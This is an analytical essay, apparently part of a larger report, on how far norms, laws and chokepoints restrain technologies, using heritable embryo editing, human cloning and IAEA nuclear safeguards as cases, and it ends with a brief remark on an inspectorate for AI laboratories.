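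Some serious scientists accept parts of the case for embryo editing. Egli, who led the Columbia work, told AZoLifeSciences that correcting a disease gene in an embryo would be far more efficient than doing so later (*Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development*, 2026). Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a pioneer of embryo research, publicly backed Manhattan Genomics. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist who helped organise the international summits, thinks embryo editing could be promising if researchers showed it to be safe, but that most of the start-ups lack scientific credibility.

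The founders can also object that the American rider applies regardless of the evidence. Even if a company solved mosaicism and demonstrated this in thousands of embryos, the rider would still bar the FDA from considering its application. If accountable companies can never get an answer at home, the work may move to places with weaker oversight. This seems to me the founders' best argument, and it supports replacing the rider with demanding conditions for approval, but not starting pregnancies now.

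The cost comparison is weaker. For most couples, the realistic alternative to embryo editing is embryo screening, which needs no new technology, rather than a $2 million treatment for a sick child. A price of $5,000 per embryo is also a poor guide to the cost of proving safety, which may require following edited animals and then people for generations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, objects to calling embryo editing prevention, because couples who edit an embryo are choosing to have a genetically related child and have other ways to become parents.

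Public opinion only partly supports the founders. Berry cited a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, and Armstrong has pointed to similar Pew results. But the 2020 survey also found that majorities in 16 of those countries considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Respondents who approved of the treatment but objected to the research it requires probably don't have a settled view.

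### How much the norm explains

One can read the events of 2025 and 2026 as a success for the norm. Preventive's $30 million is not much for a company hoping to found a new branch of medicine. It would pay for about fifteen courses of gene therapy at $2 million each. Will Harborne of LongGame Ventures said ethical concerns made his firm unwilling to invest in embryo editing in the near future. No company has announced a pregnancy, and no clinic has openly offered the procedure. The surviving start-ups talk about severe disease, safety and ethics boards, which suggests they need the approval of people who hold the norm.

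South Africa offers some evidence, from outside the market, that disapproval can change official guidance before anyone acts on it. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation.

The law and the immature technique may have held the companies back more than the norm against heritable editing did. Bootstrap's founder blamed a lack of money and investors' unfamiliarity with the business. Hysolli said that uncertain regulation may discourage investment. Manhattan's founders quarrelled. Above all, none of the companies had anything to sell, because nobody could yet produce an edited embryo and confirm that it was healthy. These problems would have kept most investors away even if nobody had thought the product was wrong.

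The norm also shows signs of weakening. *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion piece by Tie in September 2026, although the societies had asked journals to deny legitimacy to people pursuing heritable editing outside established frameworks. Two months later, *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reported an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the case for prohibition. After the Columbia results, the biologist Alexis Komor told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag". Publishing an argument does not break the norm, and open debate may even strengthen it. But if many scientists are silent only because they fear for their reputations, a few respected dissenters could quickly lead the others to speak up, as Crutzen's paper did in geoengineering.

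The second reading explains the closures better. Only one of the investors and founders quoted gave ethics as a reason for staying out, though this testimony is imperfect, since founders would have more to gain from blaming regulation than from admitting that people found their product repugnant. Still, the norm is partly responsible for the legal obstacles. Governments banned heritable editing before there was an industry to oppose the bans, largely because scientists and the public already thought it wrong or reckless. The Broad Institute's licence terms have a similar origin. Much of the norm's effect on investors may therefore come through these rules, which could outlast the disapproval behind them, except in America, where Congress has to renew the rider.

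The real test of the norm will come if somebody solves mosaicism. Estimates of when the technique will be ready differ widely. Berry suggested in 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months, and Amato thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The societies behind the moratorium expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade. Many IVF clinics could use a reliable method, and it would need no rare material that a government could withhold. Even if nearly all clinics respected the norm, at least one would probably break it.

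This is why Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before the technology moves towards clinical use, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist and fierce critic of the start-ups, doubts that anyone can stop them.

### The four questions

He Jiankui showed in 2018 that it was feasible to bring edited embryos to term. Nobody can yet do this with reasonable confidence that the child will be healthy, which most parents would require before paying for it.

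Heritable genome editing would let a few couples have a healthy, genetically related child whom they could not otherwise have. Companies could earn perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year from it in the United States, but only by selling to people with other options. So far, that prospect has attracted tens of millions of dollars in investment.

Careful developers were stopped by off-target edits and by mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. National bans and the US budget rider that blocks clinical trials closed the most valuable markets. The norm against heritable editing helped produce those laws and kept some scientists and investors away, but it did not stop He Jiankui, whose colleagues objected only in private.

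CRISPR editing became available in about 2012, and the only known violation of the restraint on heritable genome editing since then produced three children. That is a good record, but for most of that time a violation would have meant prison, a ruined career or an unsafe product, with little money to be made. The restraint has not yet been tested under strong commercial pressure with a technique that works.

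## Human reproductive cloning and the question of demand

Thirty years after Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, finds no scientific evidence that anyone has produced a cloned human being. That is a better record than that of heritable genome editing, which has led to three known births. But a norm against a technology can look strong without having stopped anyone, if hardly anyone wants the technology or nobody can make it work well enough to sell.

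### How cloning works and how often it fails

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a biologist removes the nucleus from an egg, and with it nearly all of the egg's DNA. She inserts the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin or udder cell, from the animal she wants to copy, then prompts the egg to develop as if a sperm had fertilised it. The egg has to reset the body cell's DNA so that it can direct the growth of a whole body. If this works, a surrogate mother carries the embryo to term. The offspring is in effect the donor's identical twin, born years later. Biologists first cloned frogs in 1957, according to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*.

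Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. To produce her, Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues fused 277 udder cells with eggs whose nuclei had been removed (*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, 1997). Only 29 of the resulting embryos grew far enough to transfer into ewes, and one of the 13 ewes became pregnant. The team also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells, and across the whole experiment 62% of the fetuses died, compared with about 6% after natural mating.

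Cloning monkeys took another two decades. *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018) reports that a Chinese team produced two healthy long-tailed macaques after treating the eggs with two substances that help to reset the DNA. The donor cells came from a fetus. The team had not yet succeeded with cells from adult macaques, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Broken barrier* (2018). The following year, the scientists cloned five more macaques from a monkey with an edited gene, according to the review *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*.

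Rhesus monkeys were even harder to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, found that most cloned fetuses died around day 40 of pregnancy and that the placentas were abnormal. So they moved the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the fetus, into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised embryo, which forms the placenta. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later.

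| Animals cloned | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, from adult cells (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques, from fetal cells | about 80 | 21 | 2 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method | 484 | 96 | 1, which died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, with a normal placenta | 11 | 7 | 1 |

Seven surrogates are too few to confirm the apparently large improvement. With one birth among them, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The method also uses up a fertilised embryo for every clone, which many opponents of cloning would find worse.

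Clones that survive until birth are often ill. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports a large set of experiments in which only 97 of 243 live-born piglets were healthy. Genetic engineering may have caused some of the harm, since these pigs also had altered genes, but no fertility clinic could offer parents odds nearly this poor.

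### National bans and a failed treaty

Some countries had banned human cloning before Dolly, including Spain in 1988 and Germany in 1990. Many more followed after 1997. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) compared 30 countries and found none whose laws or guidelines permitted reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. Britain, for example, passed a specific ban in 2001, and Israel chose a five-year moratorium. The United States had no national ban, only laws in some states.

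Governments agreed much less about research cloning. Scientists start with the same kind of embryo but take stem cells from it instead of placing it in a womb, hoping to grow tissue that matches a patient. Seventeen of the 30 countries did not allow research cloning, and up to 13 might have.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to negotiate a binding ban on reproductive cloning. The treaty failed because states disagreed about research cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) recounts that some states feared a ban on cloned babies alone would implicitly endorse research cloning, so they wanted to prohibit both. Countries that wanted to pursue the research could not sign such a treaty. Each side apparently preferred no treaty to the other side's version, even though both opposed cloned babies. In November 2003 a motion to postpone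 the matter passed by 80 votes to 79.

The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide what the prohibition covers. Countries that voted against it said it would not affect their scientists' work, according to JURIST's *UN backs US-supported ban on human cloning* (2005).

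UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, tried again. A working group of its bioethics committee recommended a binding convention in 2008, thought it premature in 2009 and favoured a convention or moratorium in 2010. The full committee split in 2011, with some members doubting that being a copy would harm a child as much as critics feared. The committee decided by consensus, so each member effectively had a veto. The committee called for a binding ban in 2015, but Langlois found that UNESCO had taken no steps towards drafting one. There is a binding European protocol against cloning human beings, but only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified it by then.

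The missing treaty probably mattered little in countries with their own bans. It did leave other places for a cloning project to go.

### The babies nobody could test

About three months after the announcement of Dolly's birth, the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believed that aliens had told them to clone humans, founded Clonaid. STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. Its curious no one has tried* (2020) describes Clonaid's laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, which it ran until the FDA stopped the work. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children.

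Clonaid never allowed independent testing of the babies it claimed to have cloned, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and few people believed it. A test would have been easy. Wilmut and colleagues had matched each of their lambs to its donor cells with a few DNA markers, and a laboratory could have done the same for Eve and the person she supposedly copied.

Stigma cannot explain why Clonaid has never proved that it cloned a baby, because its members wanted a clone, had the money to run a laboratory and did not mind the world's disapproval. A regulator closed their American laboratory. After that, the most likely obstacle was biology, since more experienced teams did not clone a monkey from body cells until years later.

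### The argument that the norm held

Someone who credits the norm with the absence of human clones might argue as follows:

1. By 2018 scientists could clone primates, so a competent team could probably have cloned a person.
2. Some people would have paid for it.
3. No credible birth followed.
4. Nothing apart from disapproval, and the laws that express it, would have stopped everyone who was able and willing.
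5. So the norm, with those laws behind it, held.

The safest premise is that no cloned child has been born. It isn't certain, because a cloned child would look like any other, and a family that wanted a child rather than fame would have good reason to keep the cloning secret. But if cloning succeeded as rarely in humans as it has in monkeys, a secret project would have needed many egg donors and surrogates, all of whom would have had to keep quiet too.

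The claim about feasibility is weaker. A live cloned monkey shows that primate cloning is possible, but customers would need reasonable odds of a healthy child. They would also usually want to copy someone who has already lived, whereas the first cloned macaques came from fetal cells. In humans, scientists have got only as far as embryos. They first derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a team co-led by Robert Lanza did so with an adult's cells in 2014, but neither project started a pregnancy.

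A defender of the norm could reply that human cloning remains unsafe because the norm kept anyone from working on it. This is partly true, since nobody could learn how cloned human pregnancies go without starting some. But the difficulty is mostly biological. Breeders and laboratories were free to clone animals and had good reasons to improve the method, yet Liao and colleagues still put the usual live-birth rate at 1% to 3% for most mammals and 5% to 20% for cattle.

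### Who would want a clone

Infertile couples are the obvious market for cloning, and some of its advocates have had them in mind. Most of these couples already have better options. If the man has few working sperm, a clinic can inject a single sperm into an egg. If one partner has no usable eggs or sperm, a donor can supply them, and the child will still be genetically related to the other partner. The couple can also adopt. Cloning would help only people who cannot have a genetically related child in these ways, or who refuse to use a donor. Even then, the child would be a genetic twin of one partner, born later, and would get no nuclear DNA from the other.

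There might be other customers, such as parents who have lost a child or rich people who want a copy of themselves. The trade in cloned animals suggests such wishes can be strong. Pet owners can pay $50,000 for a clone, according to IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* (2026). In Russia, Life.ru's *Хвостатый за 14 лямов* (2026) found companies asking 8 to 14 million roubles for each attempt, and warned that buyers might be paying only for a chance of success. Horse breeders also buy clones, mainly to copy champions, and the American company ViaGen has charged about $85,000. Prices may fall, because China Daily's *Dog-cloning innovation cheaper, more efficient* (2026) reports that a team in Shaanxi province has a more reliable method.

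Where pet cloning is legal, people will pay the price of a good car for a genetic copy of an animal they loved. That is the best evidence for a market in human cloning, but the two cases differ. The owner of a neutered dog has no other way to get its genes back, and the failed pregnancies and sick newborns happen to animals the owner never meets. Human cloning would need women willing to be surrogates, and any serious birth defect would affect someone's child.

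Human cloning would also be expensive. Suppose each surrogate cost $50,000. At the success rate of the 2018 macaques, a live birth would take about ten surrogates and $500,000. At the usual rhesus rate, it would take 96 surrogates and $4.8 million, and the one infant born in that experiment died within a day. Few couples could afford this, although a billionaire easily could. Low demand can therefore explain the lack of a cloning industry better than the lack of even a single clone. Low demand and poor safety also reinforce each other, because investors have little reason to pay for safer cloning if there are few customers, and unsafe cloning attracts few.

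The treaty negotiations also fit the idea that a ban is easiest to agree on when few people want what it forbids. Diplomats considered research cloning and reproductive cloning at the same time, and both use the same technique. Governments split over research cloning, which had scientists' support and offered hope of treating patients. They agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, and almost nobody supported it except Clonaid and a few enthusiasts. This isn't a clean comparison, because many people also object more strongly to cloned babies than to cloned cells.

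### Spare bodies

No country seems to have legalised reproductive cloning in 2025 or 2026, and no company openly offers it. Embryo editing, by contrast, has attracted several start-ups. The closest thing to a new market is in organs.

In March 2026 R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, said it had raised money to create non-sentient monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing. MIT Technology Review then reported, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies for people. The magazine cited a 2023 letter to stakeholders, signed by Schloendorn, about "body replacement cloning". R3 Bio called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", Silicon Canals reported. In a later statement, reproduced in Improbable Research's *How to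 Not Say No, Corporately* (2026), the company said it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates.

R3 Bio listed as an investor LongGame Ventures, whose Will Harborne had cited ethical concerns about embryo editing. R3 Bio's public plan involved monkeys, so the investment does not show that LongGame would pay for human clones. However, the firm's caution about embryo editing did not extend to every related idea. Respectable scholars have also discussed making human bodies that could never be conscious. *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) considers making them from stem cells, partly as a source of organs, and acknowledges that the ethical concerns are substantial.

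Demand of this kind could be much larger than demand for cloned children, because a rich person with failing organs has few good alternatives. But it might be met without cloning. In July 2026 the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, explains that Johnson had only had some of his adult cells turned back into stem cells, a technique that requires no cloned embryo. If scientists learn to grow organs from such cells, much of the reason for cloning a body will disappear, whether or not people object to cloning.

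### How much the case can prove

Human cloning was barely feasible, if at all, before 2018. A determined team might have managed a birth since then, but only with losses that almost no parent or doctor would accept.

Only a small number of infertile or bereaved customers, and whoever served them, stood to gain from human reproductive cloning. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what those customers would have spent.

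High failure rates, alternatives for infertile couples, national laws and general disapproval stopped people who wanted to clone humans. In the clearest case of an actual attempt being halted, the FDA stopped Clonaid through enforcement rather than stigma.

The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted since 1997, but for the first 21 of those years nobody had cloned even a monkey from a body cell. Only the eight years since then are evidence that the restraint is durable, and cloning a person probably would not have been profitable in any of them.

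Those eight years prove little, as a rough calculation shows. If there were no norm or law against cloning, and ten surrogates a year carried cloned human embryos, each with a 1% chance of a live birth, as in the usual rhesus method, the chance of no births in eight years would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. With a hundred surrogates a year, it would be 0.03%. At the 10% rate of the 2018 macaques, eight years without a birth would be very unlikely even with ten surrogates a year. Only if many people would otherwise have tried, or if human cloning works better than the rhesus figures suggest, is the absence of births strong evidence for the norm. We don't know whether either is true, so human cloning can't show that a norm can hold back something people are eager to buy.

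## How chokepoints and inspection restrain: nuclear safeguards

Several governments have wanted nuclear weapons enough to spend fortunes on them in secret, so these weapons test restraint harder than cloned babies do. Other countries have tried to stop them mainly by controlling and inspecting the material that a bomb needs. The procedure has seven steps, and in principle it suits any technology with a good chokepoint:

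1. Define the forbidden act.
2. Find an input that the act cannot do without.
3. Have everyone who holds the input declare how much they have and where.
4. Count it.
5. Inspect, both to check the count and to look for anything undeclared.
6. Resolve the discrepancies.
7. Respond if a discrepancy turns out to be a violation.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. All its other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna that reports to the United Nations. The agency calls its accounting and inspections "safeguards".

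### The material a bomb needs

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, while weapons usually use uranium with about 90%. Engineers enrich uranium by passing it as a gas through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and engineers extract it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Every bomb therefore depends on an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and few countries have either.

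The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the figures allow for losses in processing, so they exceed the amount in a finished weapon. For example, the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

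The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. These roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. According to the glossary passage quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with dummy material and finished the non-nuclear parts.

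| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium with less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

### Counts, seals and cameras

Nuclear plants keep accounts much as a warehouse does. At regular intervals the operator measures everything on the site and compares it with the books:

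material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant's nuclear material accounts rarely balance, because no measurement is exact. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one had stolen anything.

Inspectors therefore add seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what goes in and out of a store. If both are intact, an inspector can trust last month's count without measuring again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure again, and they may never learn what happened in between.

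Nuclear inspectors rarely need to open every container. If a state has emptied 5 of 100 containers and an inspector opens 20 at random, she has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If she opens 40, the chance is 93%. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification visits and other field activities at over 1,300 facilities.

### Correct and complete

All this checks whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is. Checking whether the declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors have to look for things nobody has told them about.

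Iraq exploited this gap before 1991. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year and found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Other governments learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with far wider powers.

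In response, IAEA members agreed in 1997 on the voluntary Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal whether anyone has enriched uranium there.

Such samples can reveal a violation without revealing where the material is now. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes traces at sites that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. Inspectors concluded that Iran might have moved nuclear material and equipment from these sites to an unknown place in late 2003 and early 2004. Discrepancies can also stay unresolved for many years. In *Syria* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board, the UK government praised Syria for helping to resolve questions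 that had been outstanding for fifteen years, which it did only after the Assad regime fell.

By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA had reached what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Evaluation takes years, so the lack of a broader conclusion doesn't mean that the IAEA suspects a state of cheating. In 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation (EEAS 2026).

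### When inspection deters

Inspection deters a government from cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 400 on the same scale, the chance of detection has to be above 25%. If the government also loses the gain when it is caught, a chance above 20% is enough. The biologist tempted by a forbidden experiment faced the same comparison, with colleagues in place of inspectors.

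The penalty deters a government only if the government expects others to impose it. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will do nothing, the expected penalty falls to 200, and the chance of detection needed to deter the government rises to 50%. If the government thinks it needs a bomb to survive, the gain may exceed any penalty, so that even certain detection would not deter it.

Other countries can still stop a government that breaks the rules if they have time. Detection and response together must take less time than breakout, which is the time a violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to the finished result. If inspectors take one month to notice and other governments take three months to act, breakout has to last longer than four months. Once breakout is complete, the penalty probably shrinks too, because few governments want to attack or corner a country with nuclear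 weapons.

The chance that routine inspections would find Iraq's hidden plants was close to zero. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under inspection and build one bomb within months. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have finished before anyone noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

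In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors found the problem quickly. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and so might have separated much more. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the board reported the case to the UN Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

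A deal with the United States in 1994 then froze North Korea's plutonium plants under seals and cameras, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other countries knew at once that the freeze had ended and had almost four years to respond before the test, so better inspection would not have solved the problem. Talks failed, China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and a military attack would have risked a North Korean bombardment of Seoul, which was already within artillery range.

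### Iran's shrinking margin

A 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a material no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has produced. This stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

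Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By a rough calculation, enriching one significant quantity from 60% to 90% takes about 60 separative work units. A single chain of 170 centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could finish in about four weeks. Even if inspectors met their one-month detection goal, they might give warning only when the material was ready. Building the bomb would take longer, perhaps many months, but Iran could do that in a workshop with nothing visible from outside.

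The formal response has been much slower. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, over questions that had been open for more than six years. The agency's statute obliges the board to report such a finding to the Security Council. The board put this off in June and September 2025 and at three more meetings up to June 2026, according to a joint statement by four Western governments in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the delay was meant to give Iran time to cooperate.

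On 9 September 2026 the board finally voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any resolution. After the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

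Israel had already responded by bombing Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich more uranium, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked its existing stock.

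### What inspectors can see in late 2026

The agency told its board in November 2026 that in the previous quarter it had inspected only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant. Between June and September it had no access even to Bushehr, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

| Subject | What inspectors know | What they cannot establish |
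|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | What they find on visits | What happens between visits, beyond what seals and cameras record |
| Highly enriched uranium | Its estimated amount on 13 June 2025 | Its present amount, form or location |
| Bombed enrichment plants | Damage visible in satellite images | Whether any work continues inside |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | That Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Its exact location, condition or contents |
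| Centrifuges | Counts that ended in February 2021 at the workshops | How many Iran has or is making |
| Undeclared sites | Traces and records from earlier visits | Whether Iran has hidden material or plants |

Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. They should normally check such material every month, but they have not done so for almost a year and a half. Grossi, the agency's head, said in March 2026 that he believed much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA reported that commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, but images cannot show what the vehicles carried. The new enrichment plant may be in the same tunnels. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

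Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), its foreign ministry spokesman denies that Iran broke its obligations and attributes the alleged non-compliance to the bombing. He has a point about the uranium, which inspectors were checking until the bombing. But the board found Iran non-compliant before the first strike, and Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The 2025 attacks also left 13 of the declared facilities untouched, yet the agency has recently been able to visit only Bushehr. The Western governments maintain that no technical or safety reason prevents inspectors from returning.

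Iran now bargains over inspectors' access. Its president told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. According to Grossi, an interim deal with the United States requires access, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Tehran insists on keeping key sites closed until a final deal is reached.

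### Sellers who weaken the chokepoint

A buyer needs only one willing seller, so a chokepoint works only if all the suppliers hold back. In the 1970s they often competed for the business. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, in a deal worth billions of dollars. The American company Westinghouse lost the reactor order because its government would not let it offer enrichment or reprocessing. France meanwhile agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

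India's test and these deals led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975 and published its guidelines in 1978. Members agree to sell listed items only under safeguards and to be especially careful with exports for enrichment and reprocessing. After the discoveries in Iraq, they extended their controls to equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses, and generally required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities as a condition of sale.

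The group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not legally binding and it has no inspectors. Members have also made exceptions, as in 2008, when they agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the NPT, after the United States pressed for it. American officials had strategic reasons, and reactor companies hoped for large orders.

Controls on complete plants also pushed buyers towards parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the company's suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought components from European firms, many of which willingly sold items that export rules did not clearly cover. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. It had parts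 made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, where controls were weak.

Intelligence agencies, not safeguards inspectors, exposed the network. In October 2003 American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to divert to Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later. By then the network had operated for some fifteen years, a serious failure of supplier control. Still, Libya had spent tens of millions of dollars and did not have a working enrichment plant. The controls could not stop Libya from buying parts, but because it had little industry of its own, it found turning them into a plant very hard.

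### Who inspects

Countries also have to choose whom to trust with inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), written for a research project at Uppsala University, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 had the parties inspect each other. In agreements with more parties, 53% of the mechanisms relied on the parties to inspect each other, 26% on a body that the treaty created, and 21% on an outside body, as the NPT relies on the IAEA.

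| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| New START, until Russia suspended it in 2023 | The United States and Russia, in each other's territory | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads |
| ABACC | Argentina and Brazil, through a joint agency | Nuclear material in both countries |
| Euratom | The European Union's own inspectors | Civilian nuclear material in the EU |
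| NPT | The IAEA | Nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states |

These arrangements can overlap. Hiroshima for Peace notes that EU countries accept inspections by both Euratom and the IAEA. Two rivals who inspect each other have a strong motive to be thorough, and either can withdraw access if the other cheats. Mutual inspection works less well among a hundred countries, because most could not afford an inspectorate and would not trust all the others with their secrets.

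International bodies matter most when someone suspects a violation. They handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the Uppsala data, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. They also tended to have access to wider areas, whereas parties that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, but 13 cases are few, and the data cover what agreements provide for, not how well those provisions worked. The IAEA had the authority to request a special inspection in North Korea, but its request did not get inspectors into the waste sites.

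For AI, the team recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. The nuclear comparison is more useful for the inspectorate. A government can fine or close a company on its own territory, but the IAEA can only report a state to other states.

### How much the controls explain

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more have had the industry and the scientists to build them. Nuclear weapons promised governments security and prestige, and suppliers could make money by helping. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and then built a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining. One such failure among more than 180 states in 56 years is an impressive record, given how badly some of them wanted the weapon.

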